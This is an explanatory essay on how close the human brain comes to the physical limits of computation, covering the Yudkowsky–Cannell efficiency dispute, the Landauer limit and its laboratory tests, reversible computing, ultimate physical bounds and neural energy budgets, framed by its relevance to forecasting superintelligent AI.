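# How close the human brain is to the physical limits of computation, and what those limits mean for superintelligence

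## What does it mean to say the brain is near the limits of physics?

Physics limits how much information any system, including the human brain, can process with a given amount of energy, space or time. Scientists and writers disagree about how close the brain comes to those limits. The question interests neuroscientists and computer engineers, and it is also part of a debate about how far and how fast artificial intelligence could surpass people.

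Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, said in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation is about "half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", meaning that it uses roughly half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, came to almost the opposite view in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He concluded that, given its size, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that practical hardware could do.

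An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half a million is a little under six orders of magnitude. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), which restates the dispute, rounds it to six. The two estimates, ten and half a million, differ by a factor of 50,000. The two men are mostly measuring against different limits, which helps explain the gap.

### The brain's parts and its basic numbers

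A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, summarises the textbook account. Branches called dendrites gather a neuron's input, and one long fibre, the axon, carries its output. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside the cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

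At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction where a very thin gap separates two neurons. The spike can trigger the release of chemicals that drift across the gap and slightly raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect, called the synaptic weight, changes with experience, and such changes are a large part of how the brain learns. A synaptic operation is what one synapse does when one spike arrives. People who compare brains with computers often treat it as one low-precision multiplication and addition.

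The brain does all this on about 20 watts. A watt is one joule per second, and a joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. At 20 watts, the brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day. Published figures vary somewhat. *Information Thermodynamics* (2024), a review of the physics of information in the brain, gives 10 to 20 watts, *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) gives 15 to 25, and Cannell uses 10. Demanding mental tasks use only about 5 percent more energy than rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

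The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, and recent work such as *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) still repeats the figure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and concluded that we don't know the number. With so few brains, the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, and its results put the average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and nobody has a good explanation.

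Synapses are harder to count. Carlsmith reports that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all (a hundred trillion to a thousand trillion). Most neurons are quiet most of the time. Some can fire more than a hundred spikes a second, but Carlsmith estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second. If the brain's 20 watts were shared equally, each neuron would get about a quarter of a billionth of a watt.

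The power figure is uncertain by a factor of about two, the neuron count by somewhat less, and the synapse count by a factor of ten. These uncertainties limit how exactly we can estimate the brain's efficiency, but they are far too small to explain a 50,000-fold disagreement.

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Dividing it by the machine's power in watts gives FLOP/J, the number it does per joule. For example, a computer that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts does 10^12 FLOP/J. Carlsmith uses FLOP/s to describe how powerful a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks, without assuming that anything in the brain resembles computer arithmetic.

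### Efficient at what, and at whose cost?

Efficiency is output divided by the resources used, so the term means little until someone specifies both. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the brain uses over a million times less power than the world's largest supercomputer. This compares only their power use. Comparing their efficiency also requires a task that both machines perform, and the answer depends heavily on the task. Cannell concentrates on tasks that mattered during evolution, such as seeing. He grants that there is a "quite strong" case that the brain's circuits are inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

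Computing power itself has several measures. Carlsmith points out that it includes how many operations a computer performs per second, how much it can remember, and how fast it can move information to where it is needed. A machine that can perform many operations per second but has little memory and moves information slowly will spend much of its time waiting.

Efficiency can be measured relative to the energy, volume, time, data or money used. Cannell distinguishes operations per joule, operations per cubic millimetre, the time a learned task takes, and the number of examples a learner needs. He also includes circuit efficiency, meaning how few parts and steps the brain's circuits use for a basic task, and software efficiency, which he mostly leaves aside. The brain does much better on some measures than on others. It fits into about 1,350 cubic centimetres and learns from perhaps 10 billion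 words in a long life, far fewer than recent large language models train on. But its neurons fire at most around 1,000 times a second, while a computer chip runs at about a billion cycles a second.

A single component can be near the physical limit on one measure and far from it on another. An axon, for example, may be near the limit on width but far from it on energy use. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be about as small as physics allows. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, expected the energy a neuron spends on sending one bit down an axon to be very far from the theoretical minimum, though he gave this as an expectation in an interview and not as a calculation.

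A design is on the Pareto frontier if none of its qualities can be improved without making another worse. Such a design can still do much worse on some measures than one that makes a different trade-off. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader observed that a bird may well fly further per calorie than a jet, but the jet has a higher top speed and carries more passengers. Another reader proposed measures such as the number of brain-sized intelligences produced per year, on which human biology is clearly far from a physical limit.

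Measuring by cost can also reverse a ranking. A machine that drew a hundred times the brain's power would need 2 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost 20 cents an hour. Such a machine might perform far fewer operations per joule than a brain, but its owner might never notice because the electricity costs so little.

### Three meanings of "limit"

Writers also use "limit" to mean several different things, and a car's fuel economy shows how much these can differ. Suppose a petrol car's engine turns 35 percent of the energy in its fuel into motion, and engineers think better versions of the same engine could reach 50 percent (both are round figures for illustration). The car is then within a factor of about 1.4 of what foreseeable engineering can achieve.

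Thermodynamics also limits the efficiency of any engine that burns fuel and sheds its waste heat into the air. If that limit is 80 percent at the temperatures inside this engine, the car is within a factor of 2.3 of it. But no law of physics requires a car to use fuel to move between two towns at the same height. Without friction or air resistance, the brakes could recover all the energy the engine had put in. By that standard, the car is infinitely wasteful. Both calculations are correct, so whether the car is nearly as good as possible or hopelessly bad depends on which limit we compare it with.

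For a computer, the equivalent of the frictionless car is the limit that physical law sets for every possible machine, including those nobody yet knows how to build. This limit is surprisingly loose on energy. Erasing a bit at body temperature dissipates at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. In principle, a reversible computer, which could run every one of its steps backwards, would avoid this minimum because it would never need to erase anything.

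A tighter limit applies to irreversible machines at body temperature. Irreversible, or conventional, computing erases information and dissipates its signal energy at each step. Today's chips and brains both work this way, so the Landauer limit applies to them. Yudkowsky's phrase "for its temperature" fits this meaning best. So does an older estimate by Laughlin and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. However, Yudkowsky did not say which class of machine he meant, and his readers have argued about it since. Cannell insists that he must have meant irreversible machines, because Yudkowsky attributes the waste to pumping ions along axons and dendrites, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic reversible computer.

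A still narrower limit is what foreseeable engineering can reach. It includes practical difficulties that the laws of thermodynamics don't settle, such as the energy lost along wires. Cannell's figure refers to this kind of limit. He asks how well any conventional learning machine could do with 10 watts of power, a radius of about 10 centimetres (which he ties to the problem of cooling) and a lifetime's worth of experience to learn from. Each of these conditions brings the limit closer to the brain. By his own account, if the machine can shrink, so that its wires get shorter, the gap between the brain and the limit grows from about one order of magnitude to "a few".

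Cannell nevertheless described his result as closeness to thermodynamic limits. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a blogger who writes as DaemonicSigil, criticized this description, largely because it gave the result authority it had not earned. The laws of thermodynamics have survived several revolutions in physics, so a claim that truly rests on them is about as safe as a scientific claim can be. But the claim that superconducting wires are impractical is a forecast about what people will invent, and one good invention could overturn it.

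In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell agreed that he should at least write "limits for conventional computation", which was what he had nearly always meant. He kept the substance of his claim, replying that it was about the near future. He compared himself to someone who calculates that one upcoming bomb test will not set fire to the atmosphere, and who does not need to prove that no future technology ever could.

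That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but not of the original wording. The brain could use hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit and still be about as energy-efficient as ordinary hardware of its size can get. Even with the terms clarified, the two sides would still disagree about how much energy it takes to handle a bit reliably and to do what a synapse does.

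### Why forecasters care

Forecasters want to know by what factor computing hardware could still improve on the brain before it reached a stated limit. Cannell reasons that if the practical limit were six orders of magnitude away, computers could improve by about that factor after matching the brain. At the rates of progress he assumed, this would take perhaps two decades, and much less if AI systems took over the design work. If the brain is already close to the limit, a machine that matches it is close too, and he expects slower gains from then on. Yudkowsky takes his own figure as a sign that evolution left plenty of room for a mind that needs less computation than a human one, but he refuses to derive a date from how much of any resource the brain uses. He notes that the brain runs on 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with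 20 watts.

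## What limits does physics set on computation?

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The least heat it can release by erasing one bit is called the Landauer limit, which follows from counting the computer's possible physical states.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

If a one-bit memory could hold either a 0 or a 1, and the atoms of the air around it could be in any of N arrangements, then the memory and the air together have 2N possible states. Resetting the memory to 0, whatever it held before, leaves it with only one possible state. But the laws of motion are reversible, so they never turn two different states into the same one, and the 2N possible starting states must lead to 2N different final states. Since the memory is 0 in all of them, the air must now have 2N possible arrangements, twice as many as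 before.

Entropy measures such counts. It equals k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Doubling the number of states therefore adds k ln 2 of entropy, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Heat flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by the heat divided by T, so the air must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat to gain that much entropy.

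The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin (roughly room temperature) and 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at 310 kelvin (body temperature). Physicists often measure energies this small in electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and the two figures are 0.0179 and 0.0185 eV. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of a small object's random thermal motion. It is also a convenient unit, since the Landauer limit is 0.69 kT at any temperature.

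*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) points out that ordinary logic loses information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 can come from three different input pairs, so a gate that keeps only its output loses information. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

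In principle, copying a bit to a blank destination need not dissipate any energy, because each of the two possible starting states leads to its own final state. Copying over an unknown bit must dissipate some, because it erases whatever the destination held. Steven Byrnes, one of Cannell's critics, explains in remarks reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the two bits start with four possible configurations (00, 01, 10 and 11) and end up with only two (00 and 11).

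Landauer reasoned about simple cases, mostly a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Physicists have since developed stochastic thermodynamics, which deals with small, noisy systems that may be far from equilibrium. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, set out the general rule. If all the states have the same energy, the minimum work for any computation is kT times the drop in entropy, in nats, from the distribution of inputs to the distribution of outputs. Unlike the older derivations, this rule covers computations whose output depends on the input.

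If a bit is 0 nine times out of ten, its entropy is 0.33 instead of the 0.69 of an evenly mixed bit, so a machine designed for such bits could erase one using 0.33 kT of energy. A machine designed for evenly mixed bits would still use 0.69 kT. The minimum therefore depends on the probabilities of the inputs as well as on the logic, and hardware designed for one mix of inputs wastes energy on another. Kempes and colleagues used this rule to assess the ribosome, the molecular machine that strings amino acids into proteins. They found that it uses only about ten times the minimum energy, so at least one piece of biological machinery works close to the limit.

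### Laboratory tests

For half a century nobody could test Landauer's argument, because 10^-21 joules is far too little heat to measure directly. Then physicists learned to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on it. Bérut and colleagues ran the first test in 2012, and their 2015 paper describes it in full.

Researchers suspended a glass bead two micrometres wide in water and switched a laser beam rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart. Each point acted as a trap, and the bead's position in the left or right trap stood for 0 or 1. An energy barrier of more than 8 kT separated the traps. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT. They moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the 0 side, then raised the barrier again.

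The bead released less heat when the push was slower. The curve that Bérut and colleagues fitted to their data gives about 2.3 kT for a push lasting five seconds and 1.1 kT for one lasting twenty. When they also fitted the value for an infinitely slow erasure, they got 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The limit applies only to the average over many trials. Some trials released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random jostling carried the bead the right way.

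With this method, the bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this by steering a smaller particle with electric fields that they updated a hundred times a second. The fields imitated two traps separated by a barrier of 13 kT, which was high enough to make the erasure complete. Extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, the work was 0.71 kT, with an uncertainty of 0.03. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the particle towards either side. The particle had two possible positions before and two after, so no possible state was lost, and the work was 0.05 kT. This is the most informative result of the early tests because it ties the heat to the loss of a possible state rather than to the handling of the particle.

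Later experiments on quite different systems have also been consistent with the limit. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, used tiny magnets, which resemble practical memory more than a bead in water does. A related measurement published in 2016 came within 44 percent of the limit. Yan, Xiong and Rehan (2018), in *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*, confirmed a quantum version of the principle with one trapped ion. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tracked how entropy and energy moved between parts of two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, and their measurements agreed with the theory.

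One recent experiment appears to beat the Landauer bound, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at kT ln 2. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) describes a tiny vibrating resonator that a feedback loop forces to behave like a one-bit memory. By adding a lag to the way the feedback switches, the experimenters erased the bit using over 20 percent less energy than the bound on average. The bound assumes that the random jostling from the surroundings doesn't depend on the state of the bit. The feedback loop breaks that assumption because it measures the resonator and responds to it, so the result shows where the bound applies and gives no reason to doubt the second law of thermodynamics.

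### The barrier and the heat

Cannell argues that erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes about 1 eV, roughly 56 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 at room temperature, and he bases his estimates on this higher figure. His argument starts from the energy barrier that keeps a stored bit from flipping by itself.

The chance that thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is about exp(-E/kT) at each opportunity. At 300 kelvin, a barrier of 0.1 eV is only 3.9 kT high, and the chance is about 2 percent, which is too high for any ordinary computer to work. A barrier of 1 eV is nearly 39 kT high, and the chance falls to about 10^-17. Even then, a chip with a billion bits that each had a billion opportunities a second would still have about ten errors every second.

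So a reliable bit needs a barrier far higher than the Landauer limit. The machine need not lose that much energy as heat, because whatever raises the barrier can in principle recover the energy when the barrier comes down. Similarly, a lift can carry a person up forty floors and down again using little energy if a counterweight or generator stores the energy released on the way down. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, a 13 kT barrier went down and up again in every cycle, yet slow erasure dissipated only about 0.7 kT.

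DaemonicSigil, the blogger who criticized Cannell's use of "thermodynamic limits", analyzed a more demanding case in *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). The post begins with the ordinary method, which keeps the barrier between the two states in place. To turn a 1 into a 0, the machine raises the energy of the 1 state until the particle crosses the barrier, and the particle then loses nearly the barrier's full height as heat. If the barrier is 50 kT and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each erasure releases about 25 kT of heat on average.

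DaemonicSigil simulated an alternative in which four states sit in a row. The outer two represent the bit, and the middle two serve as the barrier. The machine slowly lowers the middle states and lets the particle move into them, recovering energy. With no barrier left between the two middle states, it gently raises one of them so that the particle drifts into the other. The error rate was 10^-15, and the method used 0.81 kT on average, against roughly 20 kT in a simulation of the ordinary method. But it took about 1,200 times as long as the particle typically takes to jump between neighbouring states.

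Cannell objected that 0.81 kT was an average, whereas a computer needs each particular bit to be erased. This confuses the heat released with the reliability of the erasure. The heat varied from run to run and averaged 0.81 kT, but the erasure failed only once in 10^15 attempts. His other objection is stronger. Something physical has to move the barrier, and Cannell argued that it must itself sit in a stable state that takes about 1 eV to change. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit was, so its motion records no information that would need erasing. The reply is right in principle, and Landauer's own derivation depends on the same freedom to move energy levels.

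In practice, the energy needed to erase a bit depends heavily on the mechanism. Michael Frank, a reversible computing researcher whom Cannell had quoted in support of the 1 eV figure, explained in the discussion that he had been describing conventional designs, which erase bits by "simply discarding the signal energy". He wrote that more elaborate methods can come closer to kT ln 2 but take longer, and that most studies of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls. The laboratory tests leave it out too. Jun and colleagues did not count the energy used by the camera, laser and computer that kept their particle in place, which was vastly more than 10^-21 joules.

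DRAM, the main working memory in most computers, stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) built a silicon DRAM cell in which they could count single electrons entering and leaving. Even when they gave the charge effectively unlimited time to settle, the cell released more heat than the Landauer limit, and the excess grew as they made the erasure more reliable.

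The reason is the shape of the cell's energy landscape. In the bead experiments, the bead could rest in either of two valleys, one for each value of the bit. A DRAM cell has only one valley. A switched-off transistor holds the stored charge on the valley's slope, and when the transistor switches on, the charge runs down and releases its energy as heat. Changing the voltages moves the valley but can't split it in two. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same problem in much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

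Both sides are partly right. No law of thermodynamics requires 1 eV per erased bit. But a figure of that order is a sensible minimum for machines that discard their signal energy at each step, and Cannell was mostly discussing such machines.

### What speed costs

The Landauer limit applies to infinitely slow erasure, but a useful computer has to erase bits in finite time. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives the general form of the minimum heat for an erasure that takes a time τ as kT ln 2 + α/τ, where α depends on the device. The α/τ term is the extra heat from erasing faster, and it doubles when the time is halved.

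Friction explains the pattern. Moving a particle through a fluid twice as fast takes twice the force, and over the same distance twice the force means twice the heat. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least possible cost for a particle of this kind when an experimenter has complete control over the forces on it. In units of kT, it lies between

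ln 2 + V/(2Dτ) and ln 2 + 2V/(Dτ).

Here V is the variance of the particle's position, a measure of how far apart the two states are, and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses. The two bounds differ by a factor of four because a very fast erasure can stop as soon as the particle crosses into the correct half. The particle then travels half as far at half the speed, so it loses a quarter as much energy to friction. Proesmans and colleagues compared their optimum with earlier experiments and found that the extra energy those experiments used for speed was roughly three to six times more than necessary.

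The formula also shows why small devices can be fast. If the two states are a thousand times closer together and D stays the same, an erasure can be a million times faster for the same extra heat.

Some memories operate with little friction. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) erased a bit stored using a microscopic cantilever, which vibrates about a thousand times a second and loses its energy only gradually to the air. They trained a neural network to find efficient ways of erasing the bit. When the erasure was slow, the work required followed the usual pattern of kT ln 2 plus a term proportional to 1/τ. When the erasure was shorter than the time the cantilever takes to settle, about two vibrations, the work rose more slowly than that pattern predicts. Heat has too little time to escape, so the memory warms up during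 the erasure, and in an idealised version the minimum work becomes kT instead of 0.69 kT. At these speeds, the learned method still put the bit in the wrong state between once in a hundred and once in a thousand tries, far too often for a computer.

Quantum mechanics may set a minimum value for α. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron. Their results suggest a shortest timescale of ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature this is about 25 millionths of a billionth of a second. With ideal controls, an erasure lasting a billionth of a second, about one cycle of a computer chip, would then use less than a thousandth of a kT of extra energy. Today's hardware uses far more extra energy to run fast because of how its parts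 work, not because of this quantum limit.

### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed in 1973 that a reversible computer could in principle carry out any computation. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* describes the decades of research that followed, much of it about the time and memory such a computer would need.

Reversible computers are built from gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. One such gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and no information is lost. Applying the gate again returns the third bit to 0.

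Suppose we want to know whether three bits a, b and d are all 1.

1. Compute. One gate puts "a AND b" into a blank bit w, and another puts "w AND d" into a blank bit x. The answer is now in x, and w holds an intermediate result that nobody wants.
2. Copy the answer from x into another blank bit, y. This erases nothing, since y was known to be 0.
3. Undo the work. Applying the two gates again in the opposite order returns x to 0 and then w to 0.

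The machine now holds the three inputs and the answer, and its working memory is blank and ready for reuse. It never had to erase an unknown bit. A long calculation works the same way. If it has a trillion steps and a thousand-bit answer, an ordinary machine may erase about a trillion bits, while Bennett's machine needs to erase only the thousand bits of the answer, once the user no longer wants them.

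The machine takes about twice as long, because it does everything once forwards and once backwards. Memory is a bigger problem. A machine that keeps every intermediate result until the end needs room for a trillion of them. In 1989 Bennett found a way to save memory by doing more computation. The machine divides the calculation into stretches. It runs the first stretch, then the second, and then undoes the first. These three runs advance the calculation by two stretches, and the machine no longer has to store the point between them. Repeating this with pairs of stretches, then pairs of pairs, and so on for ten levels covers 1,024 stretches. The machine has to store only 11 intermediate points at once, but it carries out 59,049 runs, nearly 58 times as many as a machine that only went forwards.

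A reversible gate working at a finite speed still loses some energy to friction and electrical resistance. In many designs, the loss per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Running each gate in those designs ten times more slowly cuts the loss per step to a tenth, but finishing the same work in the same time then requires ten times as many gates.

Errors also force a reversible computer to erase some information. When thermal noise flips a bit, correcting it leaves the machine with a record of the error, which it must eventually erase. This takes little energy if errors are rare. With one random error per million steps, the minimum is about 0.000015 kT per step, nearly 50,000 times less than erasing a bit at every step. Reversible computing could therefore use far less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, but a noisy machine can't reduce it to zero.

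Reversible logic can also help with erasure, as a mathematician explained in a comment on DaemonicSigil's post. The method first erases a large block of random bits unreliably, which takes less energy than reliable erasure but leaves 1 percent of them as 1 instead of 0. A reversible compression program can then pack the remaining disorder into about 8 percent of the block, leaving the other 92 percent reliably blank.

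All this is possible in principle, but a gate that is reversible on paper saves no energy if its circuit still discards the signal energy. Experiments support the basic idea. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one in which electric charge moved across a resistor and released much less energy than kT ln 2, as the theory allows when no information is lost. Frank, who has spent much of his career on the subject, says much work remains before anyone can show that such machines are practical.

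### Why cooling doesn't help on Earth

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 3.8 × 10^-23 joules, 1/75 of its value at 300 kelvin.

But on Earth the surroundings are at about 300 kelvin, and heat doesn't flow from cold to warm on its own, so a refrigerator must pump it out. For each joule it removes from something at 4 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 - 4)/4 = 74 joules of work, for a total of 75 joules including the original one. This cancels the 75-fold saving from cooling, so erasing a bit again takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is room temperature, and real refrigerators need more.

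Cooling doesn't reduce the total energy needed for the barrier either, if the machine dissipates that energy each time it erases a bit. At 4 kelvin, a barrier of 0.013 eV keeps a bit as stable as a 1 eV barrier does at room temperature, but refrigeration multiplies the energy used by 75, which brings the total back to 1 eV.

Cooling can still be worthwhile for a machine that erases very little information, because the refrigerator then has little heat to remove. Some metals also lose all electrical resistance when cold, which is why engineers build superconducting circuits. In deep space, where the background temperature is about 2.7 kelvin, a computer could shed its heat without a refrigerator. But a surface at 4 kelvin radiates so little that shedding 20 watts, the power of one brain, would take a radiator of nearly two square kilometres.

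### The ultimate limits

Physics also limits how fast a computer could run and how much it could store, however its matter is arranged. The formulas for these limits, which are separate from Landauer's, use Planck's constant h (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), ħ (h/2π) and the speed of light c. E is the computer's energy, m its mass and R the radius of a sphere that encloses it.

| Limit | Formula | For one kilogram |
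|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin | at most 4E/h changes of state per second | 5.4 × 10^50 per second |
| Bremermann | at most mc²/h bits per second | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second |
| Bekenstein | at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits stored | 2.6 × 10^42 bits, if R is 10 cm |

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how quickly a quantum system can change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. A system with more energy can change faster. One joule allows up to about 6 × 10^33 such changes a second, and the figure for a kilogram counts all of its energy, including the energy of its mass, E = mc². Bremermann's limit, an older estimate that combines mass-energy with quantum uncertainty, is a quarter as high. However, a quantum computer with suitable memory might carry out the steps of a calculation with less energy than the theorem seems to require.

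Bekenstein's bound comes from the physics of black holes. Storing more information in a region takes more energy, and with enough energy the region collapses into a black hole, which holds as much information as any object of its size can.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd combined such limits to calculate the maximum computing power of one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. This computer would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. To do so it would have to turn all its mass into radiation and other particles at more than half a billion kelvin, and somehow keep them under control. Lloyd also considered crushing the kilogram into a black hole, which would process information at about the same rate but hold only about 10^16 bits, roughly a thousand terabytes, and evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds.

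Assume, as a round number, that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. For its mass of about 1.4 kilograms, Bremermann's limit is 1.9 × 10^50 operations a second, which is 35 orders of magnitude higher. The Margolus–Levitin limit is four times Bremermann's.

This enormous gap is of little use to an engineer. Nearly all the energy in the calculation is locked up in atomic nuclei. A brain that could convert its own mass to energy could run at its normal 20 watts for about 200 million years. The comparison is also between different things. The physical limit applies to changes of quantum state, which need not compute anything useful, and it is just as high for a kilogram of gravel as for a kilogram of computer chips.

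These limits also don't account for waste heat. If Lloyd's machine erased one bit per operation and somehow released only the minimum heat possible at room temperature each time, it would still give off 1.6 × 10^30 watts, about 4,000 times the output of the Sun.

The same theorem is more informative about a single practical bit. With 1 eV of energy, a bit could change state about 10^15 times a second, roughly a million times faster than a chip's clock. Today's chips run into problems with heat and wiring long before they approach this quantum limit. A thousandfold improvement in computers would transform the industry but only narrow the gap to Bremermann's limit from 35 orders of magnitude to 32.

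## What does the brain spend its energy on, and has evolution economised?

The brain's cells get nearly all their energy from glucose, which they use to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that powers most of a cell's work. *Cytoskeletal Signaling* gives the usable energy from splitting one ATP as about 20 kT, or roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules. Neuroscientists measure the brain's energy use in ATP. Most of the ATP that neurons use for signalling goes to pumping ions.

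### One spike, step by step

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated the energy used by one spike in a typical neuron of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He scaled up data from rats, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses.

1. Before the spike, the membrane's pumps push sodium ions out and pull potassium ions in, using one ATP for every three sodium ions removed. This keeps the inside of the cell about 60 thousandths of a volt negative.
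2. During the spike, sodium enters through one patch of membrane after another, along about 10 centimetres of axon within the cortex and a centimetre of dendrites. Lennie estimated that the pumps then need 920 million ATP to restore the balance, which corresponds to nearly 3 billion sodium ions.
3. The spike reaches about 17,500 synapses. Calcium flows into each axon ending and may cause a vesicle, a tiny bubble holding a few thousand molecules of the transmitter glutamate, to empty into the gap. Lennie assumed that this fails half the time. Each release uses about 23,000 ATP, which covers pumping out the calcium, rebuilding the vesicle and recycling the glutamate through neighbouring support cells. The total for all the synapses is about 210 million.
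4. The glutamate opens receptors on the receiving neurons, and sodium flows into them too. Pumping it out again takes about 1.2 billion ATP, or some 137,000 for each synapse that worked.

The whole sequence uses about 2.4 billion ATP, or 2 × 10^-10 joules. Each successful transmission at a synapse accounts for about 160,000 ATP, or 1.3 × 10^-14 joules, excluding the energy used to carry the spike to the synapse.

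Lennie's figure for the travelling spike is too high because it depends on an old measurement from the squid. A spike needs at least enough sodium to change the membrane's voltage. In the squid's giant axon, potassium starts flowing out while sodium is still flowing in, so the two currents partly cancel and the axon takes in four times the minimum. Mammalian neurons need much less. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used 1.24 times the minimum for cortical neurons. At that ratio, Lennie's travelling spike would need about 290 million ATP molecules, and the whole sequence about 1.8 billion.

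Two estimates of how many ATP molecules a rodent neuron uses per spike still appear in the literature. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* uses the older figure of 384 million, while *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* uses the corrected figure of 119 million. Neither figure includes the synapses.

### The main energy budgets

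*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) introduced the squid ratio into these estimates. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Attwell and Laughlin took data on the anatomy and ion currents of rodent neurons, assumed an average of four spikes a second, and added up the ATP that each process would need. Howarth and colleagues repeated the calculation with the lower sodium ratio and did a similar one for the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

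| Share of signalling energy | Cortex, Attwell and Laughlin | Cortex, Howarth and colleagues | Cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Receptors on the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Holding the resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Different parts of the brain divide their energy differently. The cerebellum, for example, contains vast numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells, which use most of their energy just to hold their resting voltage.

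The table also leaves out housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules and moving supplies along axons. Estimates of its share of the brain's energy range from 25 to 50 percent. Assuming a share of 25 percent, Howarth and colleagues predicted that rat cortex would use 27 millionths of a mole of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements give 33 to 50, so the prediction leaves out between about a fifth and almost half of the energy. They think uncertainty about housekeeping is the most likely reason for the gap. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, says the budgets may also understate the energy used to recycle vesicles.

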